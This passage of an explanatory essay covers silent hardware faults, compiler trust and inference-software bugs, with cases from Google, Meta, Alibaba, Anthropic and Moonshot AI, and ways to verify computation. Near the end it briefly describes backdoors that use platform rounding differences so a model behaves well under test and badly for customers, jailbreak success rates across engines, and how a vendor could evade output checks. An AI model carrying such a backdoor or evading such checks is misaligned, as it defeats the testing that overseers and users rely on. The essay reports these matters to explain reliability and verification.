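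An advanced AI on board could also write a new compiler from a description of the language. This is now plausible, since an AI agent in one 2026 experiment took less than half an hour to write an interpreter for the basic RISC-V instructions and prove properties of it. A new compiler would defend well against random faults, because it would be unlikely to contain the same wrong byte as the old one. It would defend less well against a flaw in the AI's reasoning, which might affect both the new compiler and the way the AI interprets the test. The new compiler's first executable would also still have to come from a seed or from the suspect compiler.

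Proofs are comparatively easy for a probe to carry. The xv6 proof would fit on a cheap memory card, and each generation of the probe could recheck it with a small checker, or with several independently developed ones. Rechecking requires no second compiler or contact with home, but the proof's processor model must still describe the processors the probe is now making.

Thompson warned that an alteration is harder to detect at lower levels of a system, and that one in a processor's microcode, the built-in steps behind its instructions, would be "almost impossible to detect". On a probe with only one processor design, both compilers, the proof checkers and the program that compares their results run on the same circuits. A fault there could corrupt both sides of a comparison in the same way, or make the final comparison report a false match. The false match is easier to guard against, because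 a circuit that only checks whether two streams of bits are equal needs just a handful of gates, and a probe could build it separately from its processors.

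## Processors that miscalculate while memory stays correct

A circuit can go wrong without anyone tampering with it. In data centres, memory and disks carry error-correcting codes, and network links carry parity checks, but most arithmetic circuits have no such protection. A few extra bits are enough to check a memory chip because it should return the bits it received, whereas an adder has to produce new ones. If the adder gets a sum wrong, the memory computes check bits for the wrong answer and stores a valid code word.

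Google's *Silent Data Corruption*, a notice for its cloud users, gives the example of a processor that calculates 1 + 1 = 3, possibly without any sign of an error. Chip designers could build every arithmetic circuit twice and compare the results, but this would use space and power on every chip to guard against faults that few chips have.

### A core that undid its own error

Modern processors contain several cores, each of which can run a program on its own. Rama Govindaraju and colleagues at Google reported in *Cores that don't count* (2021) that a few cores per several thousand machines miscalculated without any warning. These cores had passed the manufacturer's tests. Small changes to a program could greatly change how often one of these cores miscalculated.

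One core miscalculated AES, a standard encryption method. It encrypted data wrongly but made a matching mistake when decrypting, so the original data came back intact. Decrypting the same data on any other core produced gibberish.

A toy cipher shows how this can happen. To encrypt a number, add a secret key, and to decrypt it, subtract the key. With a key of 5, a sound core turns 12 into 17 and back into 12. Suppose a defect makes one core read the key as 6. It turns 12 into 18, then subtracts 6 and gets 12 again. A sound core that receives the 18 subtracts 5 and gets 13. If E and D are correct encryption and decryption, and E′ and D′ are the faulty core's versions, then

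D′(E′(m)) = m

D(E′(m)) ≠ m

Encrypting something and decrypting it again is a natural way to test a core. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of the three main kinds of check in the industry's tests for faulty processors. Google's core would pass because the defect affects both halves of the test. A known-answer test would do better. For example, the tester encrypts 12 with the key 5 and checks that the result is 17, an answer obtained elsewhere.

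### How common faulty processors are

Another fault that engineers described in 2021 depended on the exact numbers in the calculation. One core at Meta returned 0 instead of 156 for the whole part of 1.1⁵³, but correctly returned 142 for 1.1⁵². A program on that core calculated the sizes of some files as 0 and skipped them. Meta (2025) reports that rows went missing from the output as a result.

The first precise count came from Alibaba's cloud business. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, tested more than a million processors over 32 months and found that 3.61 in every 10,000 were faulty. The rate ranged from 0.08 to 9.3 per 10,000 across nine processor designs, and newer designs did no better than older ones.

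One of Alibaba's faulty processors failed on an instruction that programs use to compute checksums. A storage program kept reporting mismatches in users' data, and engineers needed weeks to find the cause. A check on a stored goal could fail in the same way, and the machine might then "repair" a correct record.

Recent estimates are higher. In 2025 Meta put the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, and in 2026 Vavelidou and colleagues at Stanford and Google gave about the same figure for the large data-centre companies. Better tests may explain part of the increase. Meta contrasts its figure with bit flips from radiation, which engineers had reduced to about one fault per million devices. Most of the silent errors that worry these companies therefore come from permanent defects in the chips, not from cosmic rays.

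### What bad chips do to AI training

Training a large language model can occupy thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, for weeks or months. At each step, the GPUs compute gradients, lists of numbers that the training program uses to adjust the model's weights. The GPUs usually pool their gradients, so one faulty chip can affect the whole model.

Google estimated that silent corruption affected Gemini's training every week or two, and Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to it. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance. That is one incident per two million GPU-hours or so, or about one every five days on a cluster of 16,000 GPUs, the size Meta used for Llama 3.

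Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied real faults in 15 machines that a cloud provider lent them after the machines failed its tests. They paired each one with a healthy machine, trained the same model on both, and fixed the order of operations so that any difference had to come from the fault.

Researchers first compared the outputs of each part of the model and replaced wrong values with right ones before continuing, so that errors could not build up. Three of the 15 machines made no errors under these conditions, while the worst got almost 3% of the numbers wrong in one type of calculation. The researchers then let errors build up within each step and corrected the weights after it. The error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size.

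Finally, Ma and colleagues let the machines train without correction. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, stayed nearly identical to the healthy machines' loss, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy machines' weights. On one machine, nothing differed until step 450, and then its weights quickly began to drift. The weights drifted at about the same rate on most machines, even though some made far more errors than others. The researchers infer that an error only has to change the path of training slightly, and further training then increases the difference.

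When the team trained an existing model further on question-answering tasks, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from those of the healthy machine's model no more than they would have if the training data had been shuffled. But on one machine, the loss jumped near the end of training on one task, and the resulting model scored zero on it.

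The faults were also hard to observe. Frequent comparisons left the chips idle more of the time. One machine hardly ever made errors in the first experiment but made them at every step in the second.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) introduced controlled faults while training models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights on a single GPU. Their software flipped a bit in one input just before selected matrix-multiplication instructions and restored the bit just afterwards, so the input was correct again before anything else could read it.

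The effect depended on which bit they flipped. Each 16-bit number used one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale, and seven for the fraction, which holds the digits. Flipping the sign bit of 0.5 gives −0.5, flipping the top fraction bit gives 0.75, and flipping the top exponent bit gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In the first experiment, only exponent flips measurably worsened the model. Sign flips did not, presumably because they affected only a small share of the multiplications. The sign error at OpenAI, by contrast, was in the program and reversed every reward.

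How often the faults struck mattered too. Without faults, the smallest model reached a loss of 4.30 after 1,000 steps. With one damaging type of fault, the loss was:

| Steps with a fault | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Every step | 7.38 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |

Altenbernd and colleagues then added a detector that checks for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates and repeats any step where it finds one. In runs of 10,000 steps, faults raised the final loss of the 350-million-weight model from 3.25 to 3.37, which set it back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps. With the detector, the loss returned to 3.25, and training took about 1% longer.

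That result is encouraging but somewhat overstates how well the method works. The team chose the most damaging faults and switched them off whenever the program repeated a step, while a real defect might recur. They also flipped one bit at a time, but *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) found that single-bit flips are a minority in simulations of faulty GPU circuits. In Alibaba's processors, errors in this kind of arithmetic mostly changed the fraction, which would rarely cause a jump large enough to notice.

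Engineers store the weights when training ends, and a checksum computed then protects any errors training left in them, including those caused by a brief fault in the interpreter.

### Circuits written in memory

Most chips have circuits that can't be changed after manufacture. Users can change the circuit of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), because bits in its configuration memory determine what each part does and which wires connect. Space engineers like FPGAs because they can install a new design after launch, but radiation can flip the configuration bits.

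A small part of such a chip might compare two bits, a and b, and output 1 if a is greater. It does this by looking up the answer in a table with one entry for each possible input:

| a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If a particle flips the third entry to 0, the circuit will fail to report that a is greater until something rewrites the table, even though the particle is gone in an instant.

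Designers often protect circuits in SRAM-based FPGAs with triple modular redundancy. Sterpone and Violante (2005), in *Analysis of the robustness of the TMR architecture in SRAM-based FPGAs*, tested this protection by flipping configuration bits and found that up to 13% of the flips got past it.

One weak point is the wiring of the three copies, which some of the configuration bits control. *On the Optimal Design of Triple Modular Redundancy Logic for SRAM-based FPGAs* (Kastensmidt, Sterpone and colleagues, 2007) explains that a flip in one of these bits can connect signals from different copies. If the flip joins a wire in copy 1 to a wire in copy 2, and both copies then give the wrong answer, they outvote copy 3, which is still correct.

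Kastensmidt and colleagues looked for the best places to put voters to reduce the harm from such connections. Engineers were still studying the question in May 2026, when Nicolini, De Sio and colleagues presented *Reliability Analysis of TMR Configurations in SRAM-Based FPGAs Using Static Evaluation* at a conference.

Most designers also use scrubbing. A controller regularly reads the configuration memory and corrects flipped bits, or writes a clean copy over it. In the example, the third entry becomes 1 again and the comparison works. Ordinary error correction works here because part of the hardware's logic is stored as data.

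Scrubbing doesn't undo anything the circuit did before the repair. If the faulty comparison made a counter skip a number, the counter will continue from the wrong value. Scrubbing also can't repair a burnt-out transistor, and if the clean copy contains a design mistake, scrubbing will keep restoring it. The controller and the clean copy belong to the trusted base.

### Testing a fleet with known answers

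Data-centre companies look for faulty processors mainly with known-answer tests. Alibaba uses a set of 633 test programs. About 90% of the faulty processors it found failed these tests before going into service. Some of the others had passed several rounds of tests before failing one.

Meta runs two kinds of test for processors that miscalculate. One runs on machines that are out of normal use for maintenance and covers the fleet every 45 to 60 days. The other runs for milliseconds or seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. A Meta engineer told Data Center Knowledge that the short tests would find 70% of the fleet's corruptions within 15 days, but that only the longer maintenance tests could find the rest.

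Tests cannot cover every input. Two 64-bit numbers can form about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years. Even an input that can trigger a fault may not reveal it during a test, because many faults also depend on what the processor was doing just before.

Vavelidou and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated processor in which one signal is permanently stuck at "ready". The program loads a number and then runs the same multiplication on it twice. The first multiplication starts before the number has arrived and uses 0 instead. The number has arrived by the second multiplication, so that answer is right. A permanent fault can therefore make an instruction fail once and then work on the same inputs.

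Real servers behaved similarly. Vavelidou and colleagues took instructions that had failed inside long programs and ran each one alone for 100 hours on every core, using the inputs that had caused the failure. Only one server failed again. Within the long programs, an instruction that failed in one place often worked in more than 99% of the other places it appeared.

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual small test programs missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs at ByteDance. The company now replays the exact training work and data that went wrong, and has dealt with 40 incidents this way, but it can only do this after someone suspects an error.

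Meta also has a method that needs no test programs. It looks for cores on which software crashes or raises errors unusually often, and Meta reports that it outperforms the tests by 41%. The method would miss a core that produces only plausible wrong answers.

### Doing the work twice

Many faults are intermittent, so repeating an instruction on the same core can reveal them. Vavelidou and colleagues wrote a tool that adds such repetitions to any program and compares the results. They tested it on more than 3,000 faulty or suspect Google servers, where it found 39% more defective servers than the checks already built into the same test programs. Repeating every arithmetic instruction made the programs about 2.2 times slower, but comparing the results less often still caught most of the faulty servers.

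Comparing repeated runs on the same core can't detect a fault that gives the same wrong answer every time. Google's encryption fault was of this kind, so the results would have matched.

A second machine would have produced a different result. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a spare group of chips to a training run. At each step, the spare repeats the work of one regular group and compares gradients. If there are 1,000 regular groups and the spare checks them in turn, within 1,000 steps it will catch any group that errs at every step. If a group errs only once, the spare has a 1 in 1,000 chance of checking it at that step. Meta describes a similar scheme, and Google used spare machines to look for such errors while training Gemini.

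Two chips of the same design will also agree on the wrong answer if the design itself is wrong. A chip of a different design would expose the mistake, but different designs often round numbers differently, so engineers would have to decide how large a difference counts as an error.

### Checking a product without recomputing it

Some answers take much less computation to check than to produce. AI training consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual method takes n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the product with only 3n².

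Suppose a processor reports that C is the product of A and B. The checker picks a column r of random 0s and 1s, and compares A(Br) with Cr. Multiplying a matrix by a single column is quick, and if C is right, the two results always match. For example, with a semicolon between rows, let

A = [1 2; 3 4]

B = [5 6; 7 8]

The correct product AB is [19 22; 43 50], but the processor returns C, which has 51 in place of 50. If r is (1, 1), then Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93). Cr is (41, 94), so the check exposes the error. If r is (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the check misses the error. Of the four possible values of r, only (1, 1) and (0, 1) expose it.

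Freivalds showed that a wrong product passes a random check at most half the time, so 20 independent checks miss an error less than once in a million times. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the 20 checks add about 0.6% to the work. The column has to be random because a fixed one always misses certain errors. With (1, 1), for example, the check only compares the sums of rows, so a row of 42 and 51 would pass in place of 43 and 50.

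The check can still fail if the same core does the multiplication and the checking. Suppose the core always reads the 4 in A as 0. It returns [19 22; 15 18], then uses the same wrong A in the check. With r = (1, 1), both sides are (41, 33), and they match for every other r too. As with the encryption fault, the remedy is to run the check on a different core.

Another difficulty is that AI chips round nearly every result, so the two sides rarely match exactly. The checker has to allow a small difference, so small errors can go undetected. Ma and colleagues tried a related method, which adds checksums to the matrices, on their faulty machines and found it unreliable. Altenbernd and colleagues think the faults may have been outside the circuits that multiply matrices. They also note that many other steps in training have no comparable shortcut.

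### Taking bad parts out of service

When a company finds a faulty core, it usually withdraws the whole processor or machine, according to Wang and colleagues. This wastes many good cores, since only one core was bad in about half of the faulty processors at Alibaba. But the waste is small overall because there is about one fault per thousand devices, and withdrawing it all means nobody has to prove that the other cores are sound.

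A machine alone in space has no such supply of replacements. It would have to keep using the good cores of a damaged processor, and the program that decides which cores are good would have to run on one of that processor's cores. Retiring faulty parts also doesn't fix a design mistake, because the spares contain it too.

Taking a faulty part out of service doesn't correct the results it has already produced, and can make them unusable. If Google's faulty core had encrypted a machine's stored goal, the machine could have read the goal while it used that core. After a switch to a sound core, the encrypted file would be unchanged, but decrypting it would produce gibberish. Before scrapping such a core, engineers should use it to decrypt everything it has encrypted.

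## Language models that behaved differently with unchanged weights

Language models can also go wrong on working chips, because it takes a lot of software to turn a model's weights into text. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. They hold most of what the model has learned about how to behave, including which requests to refuse, so they are the closest thing it has to a stored goal. Nobody can read a goal directly from the weights, but a company can hash the file to check whether any of it has changed.

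### From weights to words

A chatbot or coding assistant produces a reply in roughly these steps:

1. The surrounding program gathers the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the conversation so far and a list of tools the model may use, such as a web search.
2. A prompt template arranges this material in the layout the model saw in training, with markers that show who is speaking.
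3. Kernels, which are small programs compiled for a particular chip, combine the text with the weights and give a score to every token the model knows. A token is a word or part of a word.
4. The sampler turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, with the new token added to the text, until the reply is complete.
6. The surrounding program shows the reply to the user, or carries out any tool calls in it.

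Engineers call the software that runs the middle steps an inference engine. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the sampler picks tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely one.

Two correct engines can produce different words because of rounding. Many models use bf16, a 16-bit number format. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, explain that neighbouring values in bf16 differ by roughly 1/256 to 1/128 of their size. Between 256 and 512, for example, bf16 can represent only even numbers. If an engine rounds after every addition, 256 + 1 gives 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 256 + 2 = 258. Engines add thousands of numbers in whichever order is fastest, and that order depends on the chip, the kernel and often on how many requests the engine is handling. When two tokens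 have almost the same score, rounding can determine which one the engine picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

Converting the weights to a coarser format, by contrast, changes the stored weights themselves. Sandha and colleagues trained a small correction to the behaviour of a model with 120 billion weights. When they merged it into a version of the model that stores many weights in 8 or 4 bits, rounding erased 93% of the correction. A hash computed after the merge would not reveal this loss, because it would match the already rounded weights.

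### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

In August 2025, more and more users reported that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs.

From August 5, the first bug sent about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had configured for an upcoming feature, conversations of up to a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers caused many more requests to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up requests usually went to the same server, so some users had a bad session while others noticed nothing.

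The second bug corrupted the choice of tokens. On August 25, Anthropic installed a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit. An answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The bug affected two Opus models for three days and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

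The third bug was in a compiler. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that on TPUs the most likely token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero, when the sampler should always choose it. The models calculated probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format, but part of a TPU works natively with 32-bit numbers, so the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. As a result, operations that should have identified the same token as most likely identified different ones.

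A simplified sampler with invented numbers shows how a token can disappear this way. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.4010 and token B has 0.4005. In bf16 both round to about 0.4004. The sampler builds a shortlist in two operations:

1. The first operation works in 16 bits and puts the likeliest token at the top. It finds a tie and takes the token that comes first in the vocabulary, which happens to be B.
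2. The second operation works in 32 bits and adds the runners-up, meaning every token except the likeliest. It finds that A is the likeliest, so it leaves A out.

The shortlist now contains B twice and omits A. Each operation worked correctly by its own standard, and the compiler's conversion was an intended feature, switched on by default.

Anthropic worked around the problem with a patch. In late August 2025, it rewrote the sampler to remove the mismatch and took out the patch, which no longer seemed necessary. But the patch had also been masking a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The method should have risked errors only among unlikely tokens. For certain models and numbers of simultaneous requests, however, it returned completely wrong results, and the most likely token could go missing again.

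This bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, though it never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4. The company then switched to an exact method, which took little extra time.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, and it normally tries changes on a small group of servers first. None of this revealed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The evaluations were also noisy. If a model gets 80% of 500 questions right, chance moves the score by about 1.8 points from one set of questions to another. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and every one of those answers comes out wrong, the score falls by only 0.6 points. Each bug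 also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to any one cause, and privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read.

Testing the model on a correctly configured server can't reveal that requests are going to a different server, so Anthropic decided to run its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

Anthropic blamed only infrastructure bugs and did not mention checking the weights. But it described no change to a weights file, so a checksum on that file would presumably have passed throughout. This is a little less certain for the misrouted requests, because the servers for long conversations may have held a different version of the weights. Even then, each server's file would have matched its own checksum.

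### A program that deleted the model's reasoning

In April 2026, Anthropic explained another series of complaints, this time about Claude Code and two related products. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the causes were all in the program around the model, and the inference engine was working properly.

A bug in Claude Code made the model lose track of its plans. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later refer back to why it made each change. On March 26, Anthropic released an update meant to make sessions cheaper to resume by deleting old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the program kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the program also deleted the current turn's reasoning.

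Suppose the model renames a function in one file and reasons that it must make the same change in nine others. At the next turn, it has access to the new name but not the plan. It might leave the other nine files unchanged, or treat the new name as a mistake and change it back. Users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive, and said its choice of tools was odd.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display of reasoning suppressed it in most of the sessions where engineers might have seen it. They took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on April 10. Afterwards they had two Claude models review the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

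The other two causes were decisions that turned out badly. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the model's default thinking time, then reversed the change on April 7 after complaints. On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final reply. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but one evaluation in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

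A checksum on the system prompt would have detected the new line, but Anthropic had added the line on purpose. The company had failed to predict how the models would respond.

### Six ways to run the same weights

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, tested how much the engine alone matters. They ran five models, with 4 to 30 billion weights, on five popular engines and on a reference implementation called transformers. The weights, prompts and type of chip stayed the same. They set the temperature to zero and ran one request at a time. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level maths problems, three of the models scored as follows (in % correct):

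| Engine | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformers | 78.5 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| vLLM | 78.3 | 83.9 | 91.7 |
| SGLang | 78.2 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| llama.cpp | 78.2 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| LMDeploy | 73.5 | 84.5 | 91.8 |
| Ollama | 61.9 | 74.3 | 91.8 |

The DeepSeek model's scores span 16.6 points, while Qwen3 30B's hardly differ. The DeepSeek model's answers on Ollama differed from the reference on more than 360 of the problems.

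Two of Ollama's default settings explain much of the gap. Ollama added an extra marker to the start of the prompt, even though the researchers had set it to use the prompt unchanged. Removing the marker raised the DeepSeek model's score by 7.4 points. Ollama also penalized repetition by a factor of 1.1, and switching this off raised the score by 11.7 points.

A repetition penalty typically divides the score of any token that has already appeared. Suppose the right digit scores 20, a wrong one scores 19, and only the right one has appeared before. Dividing by 1.1 lowers the right digit's score to 18.2, so the engine outputs the wrong digit even though the weights gave the right one a higher score. Solving a maths problem usually requires writing the same numbers several times, so the penalty badly hurts accuracy there.

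Smaller differences came from rounding and from shortcuts that make engines fast. For example, LMDeploy chose arbitrarily between tokens with equal scores. When Pape and colleagues made it choose the way the reference does, the DeepSeek model got seven fewer of the 198 questions right on a science test. None of these shortcuts consistently raised or lowered test scores.

Pape and colleagues also tried JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to make models answer requests they should refuse. The engine made a noticeable difference only to the DeepSeek model, whose refusals were already unreliable. The share of successful attacks on it varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines, while nearly all attacks on Llama 3.1 8B failed on every engine. On vLLM, 52% of attacks succeeded against the DeepSeek model and 2% against Llama.

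Small software changes can alter a model's replies even within one engine. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) replaced only the software for attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it, and this changed the replies to 39 to 55% of prompts, depending on the test.

Verma also shows that the software for scoring a model can go wrong in the same way as the software for running it. Qwen3-8B solved 93% of the GSM8K problems when replies were limited to 1,024 tokens, but only 0.08% when the limit was eight, because it had no room to reach an answer. In another experiment, Verma used three rules to pick out the final answers from the same saved replies, and the score ranged from 55% to 90%. A sound model can therefore fail a known-answer test because of a fault in the test.

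It can also pass an unsound one. If a compiler changes 1% of a model's decisions, 100 random tests will miss this 37% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 tests in a row without a difference. In *ProCerDCL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that determines when there is enough evidence. They tested classification models on slightly altered versions of each input, across 840 combinations of input and compiler. The tool concluded that the compiled model disagreed with the original at most one time in a thousand in 817 cases, and more often in four. In the other 19, there wasn't enough evidence to decide.

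Those figures suggest that ordinary compilation rarely changes a decision. But a language model makes a decision for every token, so even one change per thousand decisions would mean about two changes in a 2,000-token reply.

### The vendors of Kimi K2

Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K2, and many other companies began to sell access to it. Users then complained that the model was less reliable with some vendors than with others, especially when it called tools. In response, Moonshot began sending each vendor the same 4,000 requests and comparing the results with those of its own service. It publishes the comparisons in the *K2 Vendor Verifier*.

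The comparison measures how closely a vendor's model agrees with the official service about when to call a tool, and what share of its tool calls have a valid form. In November 2025, the official service made 1,274 tool calls with one version of the model, all of them valid. Several vendors also reached 100%, but only 72% of Together's calls were valid. Nebius's model made 644 calls, and its agreement with the official service was 51%. Because the sampler is random, the official service agrees with its own earlier answers only about 84% of the time, so Moonshot accepts agreement above 80%. With another version of the model, the vendor Chutes recorded nearly twice as many tool calls as the official service.

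A low score doesn't show whether the vendor altered the weights. Some vendors convert weights to a coarser format to save money, and others run the original weights with the wrong template or settings. A checksum on the weights would catch only the first problem. The software developer Simon Willison commented that even knowing a vendor's number format doesn't seem to be enough to predict the model's performance. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that wrong sampler settings caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores.

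An account on the blog of vLLM, an open-source engine, clearly belongs to the second group. An engineer ran Moonshot's own weights on vLLM and got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from the official service. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces the failures to three causes:

- vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text when it should have replied. For security reasons, vLLM gives a template only the options that the template explicitly declares, and Kimi's template had not declared this one.
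- vLLM turned empty messages into a small data structure. The template expected text, so it printed the structure's code into the prompt.
- The program that reads tool calls expected names such as "functions.search:2". When the model wrote "search:2", the program threw away the whole call.

The engineer and Moonshot fixed the first two problems by editing the template, without changing the weights. The number of valid calls then rose to about 1,000. The model's choices about when to call a tool now matched the official service's 84% of the time, about as often as the official service's own choices match across repeated runs.

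About a quarter of its calls were still invalid. In some of them, the model called tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator that had appeared earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with a separate program, the Enforcer, which stops the sampler from choosing tokens that don't match an available tool. The official model's perfect record therefore depends partly on software that doesn't come with the weights. Without that software, even an exact copy of the weights, verified by hash, can still call unavailable tools.

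### Checking replies token by token

Repeating a request is a poor way to check a vendor, because replies can differ even when nothing is wrong. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one engine ran the same prompt through the same model 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different replies. The paper's own method distinguishes such harmless variation from real faults.

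It makes use of the way many samplers choose at random. The sampler draws a random number for each token, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can generate the same ones. A checker runs the prompt and the vendor's finished reply through a trusted copy of the model, which is faster than writing a new reply. At each position, the checker then calculates

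gap = highest total − total for the vendor's token

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the totals for the next word are:

| Token | Score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| coffee | 4.2 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| gravel | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If the vendor's reply has "tea", the gap is 0. If it has "coffee", the gap is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it has "gravel", the gap is 4.7, and something is probably wrong. One token is weak evidence, so the checker limits the effect of extreme values, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs known to be correct.

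In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the vendor followed the specification. After 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original. It usually needed a few thousand tokens to detect an engine that used the right weights but stored intermediate results in 8 bits.

Small deviations were harder to find. With one model, the method could reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the checker and the vendor used matching chips, but not when they used different chips, even after 10,000 tokens. The researchers also simulated a bug that replaced 1% of the sampler's choices with a random pick from the two most likely tokens. In the same model, averaging the gaps did not reveal this bug, but counting only the largest gaps did.

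Someone also has to decide which differences are harmless. For that model, one widely used implementation differed from the reference about as much as the engine with 8-bit intermediate results did. Karvonen and colleagues left that implementation out of their main standard for acceptable noise, and they leave it to the user to decide whether to accept such differences.

A November 2025 test applied the method to five vendors of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero, where the checker needs no seed. Groq's replies stayed close to the original model's. SiliconFlow's looked like those of a model with 8-bit weights, which is what it advertised. The other three vendors' replies diverged more, and two of these vendors, Cerebras and DeepInfra, turned out to use an older template with an older system prompt. Replies can diverge more either because a vendor altered the weights or because it ran them differently,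 so finding out which happened takes further investigation.

The method requires the weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model such as Claude, although Anthropic could. A dishonest vendor could also evade it by running the proper model only at temperature zero and a cheaper one the rest of the time. The trusted copy also depends on an interpreter. If it ran on TPUs with the compiler bug that Anthropic found, it might drop the same tokens as the system it was checking. A copy on ordinary processors would have been more likely to reveal the bug, for the same reason that Wheeler's test for altered compilers needs an independent compiler.

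### Skill, refusals and aims

No model in these cases started to pursue a coherent new goal. The faults caused stray characters, failed tool calls, forgotten plans and, for one model, a moderate change in how often it refused harmful requests.

This is unsurprising given how these models work. A fault in the sampler may change one token, but the same weights still score the next one, so the model often recovers. To give the model a new aim, a fault would have to push thousands of choices in the same direction while leaving the writing otherwise competent. Rounding errors don't push choices in a consistent direction. The compiler bug did, because it sometimes removed the most likely token, but occasionally losing that token doesn't amount to an aim. Whether the bug occurred also depended on things like the number of simultaneous requests, not on the subject.

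The reversed reward at OpenAI produced a coherent new aim during training, when software was updating the weights at every step and the effect of the error could build up. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the effects of a fault in the inference engine can't build up in them from one conversation to the next.

These cases provide less evidence about changed aims than their number suggests, because hardly anyone was testing for them. The engine comparisons mostly counted correct answers, and the Kimi tests counted tool calls. Only the jailbreak experiment measured something close to a model's values, and it covered two models. A model that solved every maths problem but gave slightly slanted advice would have passed almost all of these tests.

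A fault in the surrounding program could change a model's aims much more easily than a fault in the sampler could, because the program gives the model instructions in words. If the program loaded the wrong system prompt, a capable model might competently carry out the wrong task. The two Llama vendors made this kind of mistake when they used an outdated system prompt, though it seems to have been harmless.

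An attacker could also prepare the weights in advance. Pape and colleagues cite recent security research that uses rounding differences between platforms to activate backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model. The model can then behave well when engineers test it on one kind of chip and badly when customers run it on another, even though the file and its hash are the same.

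## Archives that store a description of the machine with the data

A library can keep a file for decades with every checksum matching and still be unable to open it because nobody has the program that reads it. Archivists often face this problem, and they usually avoid it by converting files to newer formats while someone still understands the old ones. If nobody may be around to do that, the archive has to store an explanation of how to read the file along with it.

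### Where the explanations end

A committee on space data wrote the best-known standard for such archives, the Open Archival Information System (OAIS) reference model. The 2025 edition is ISO's *Space Data System Practices*. In OAIS, "representation information" means whatever readers need to understand the bits, besides the data and what they already know.

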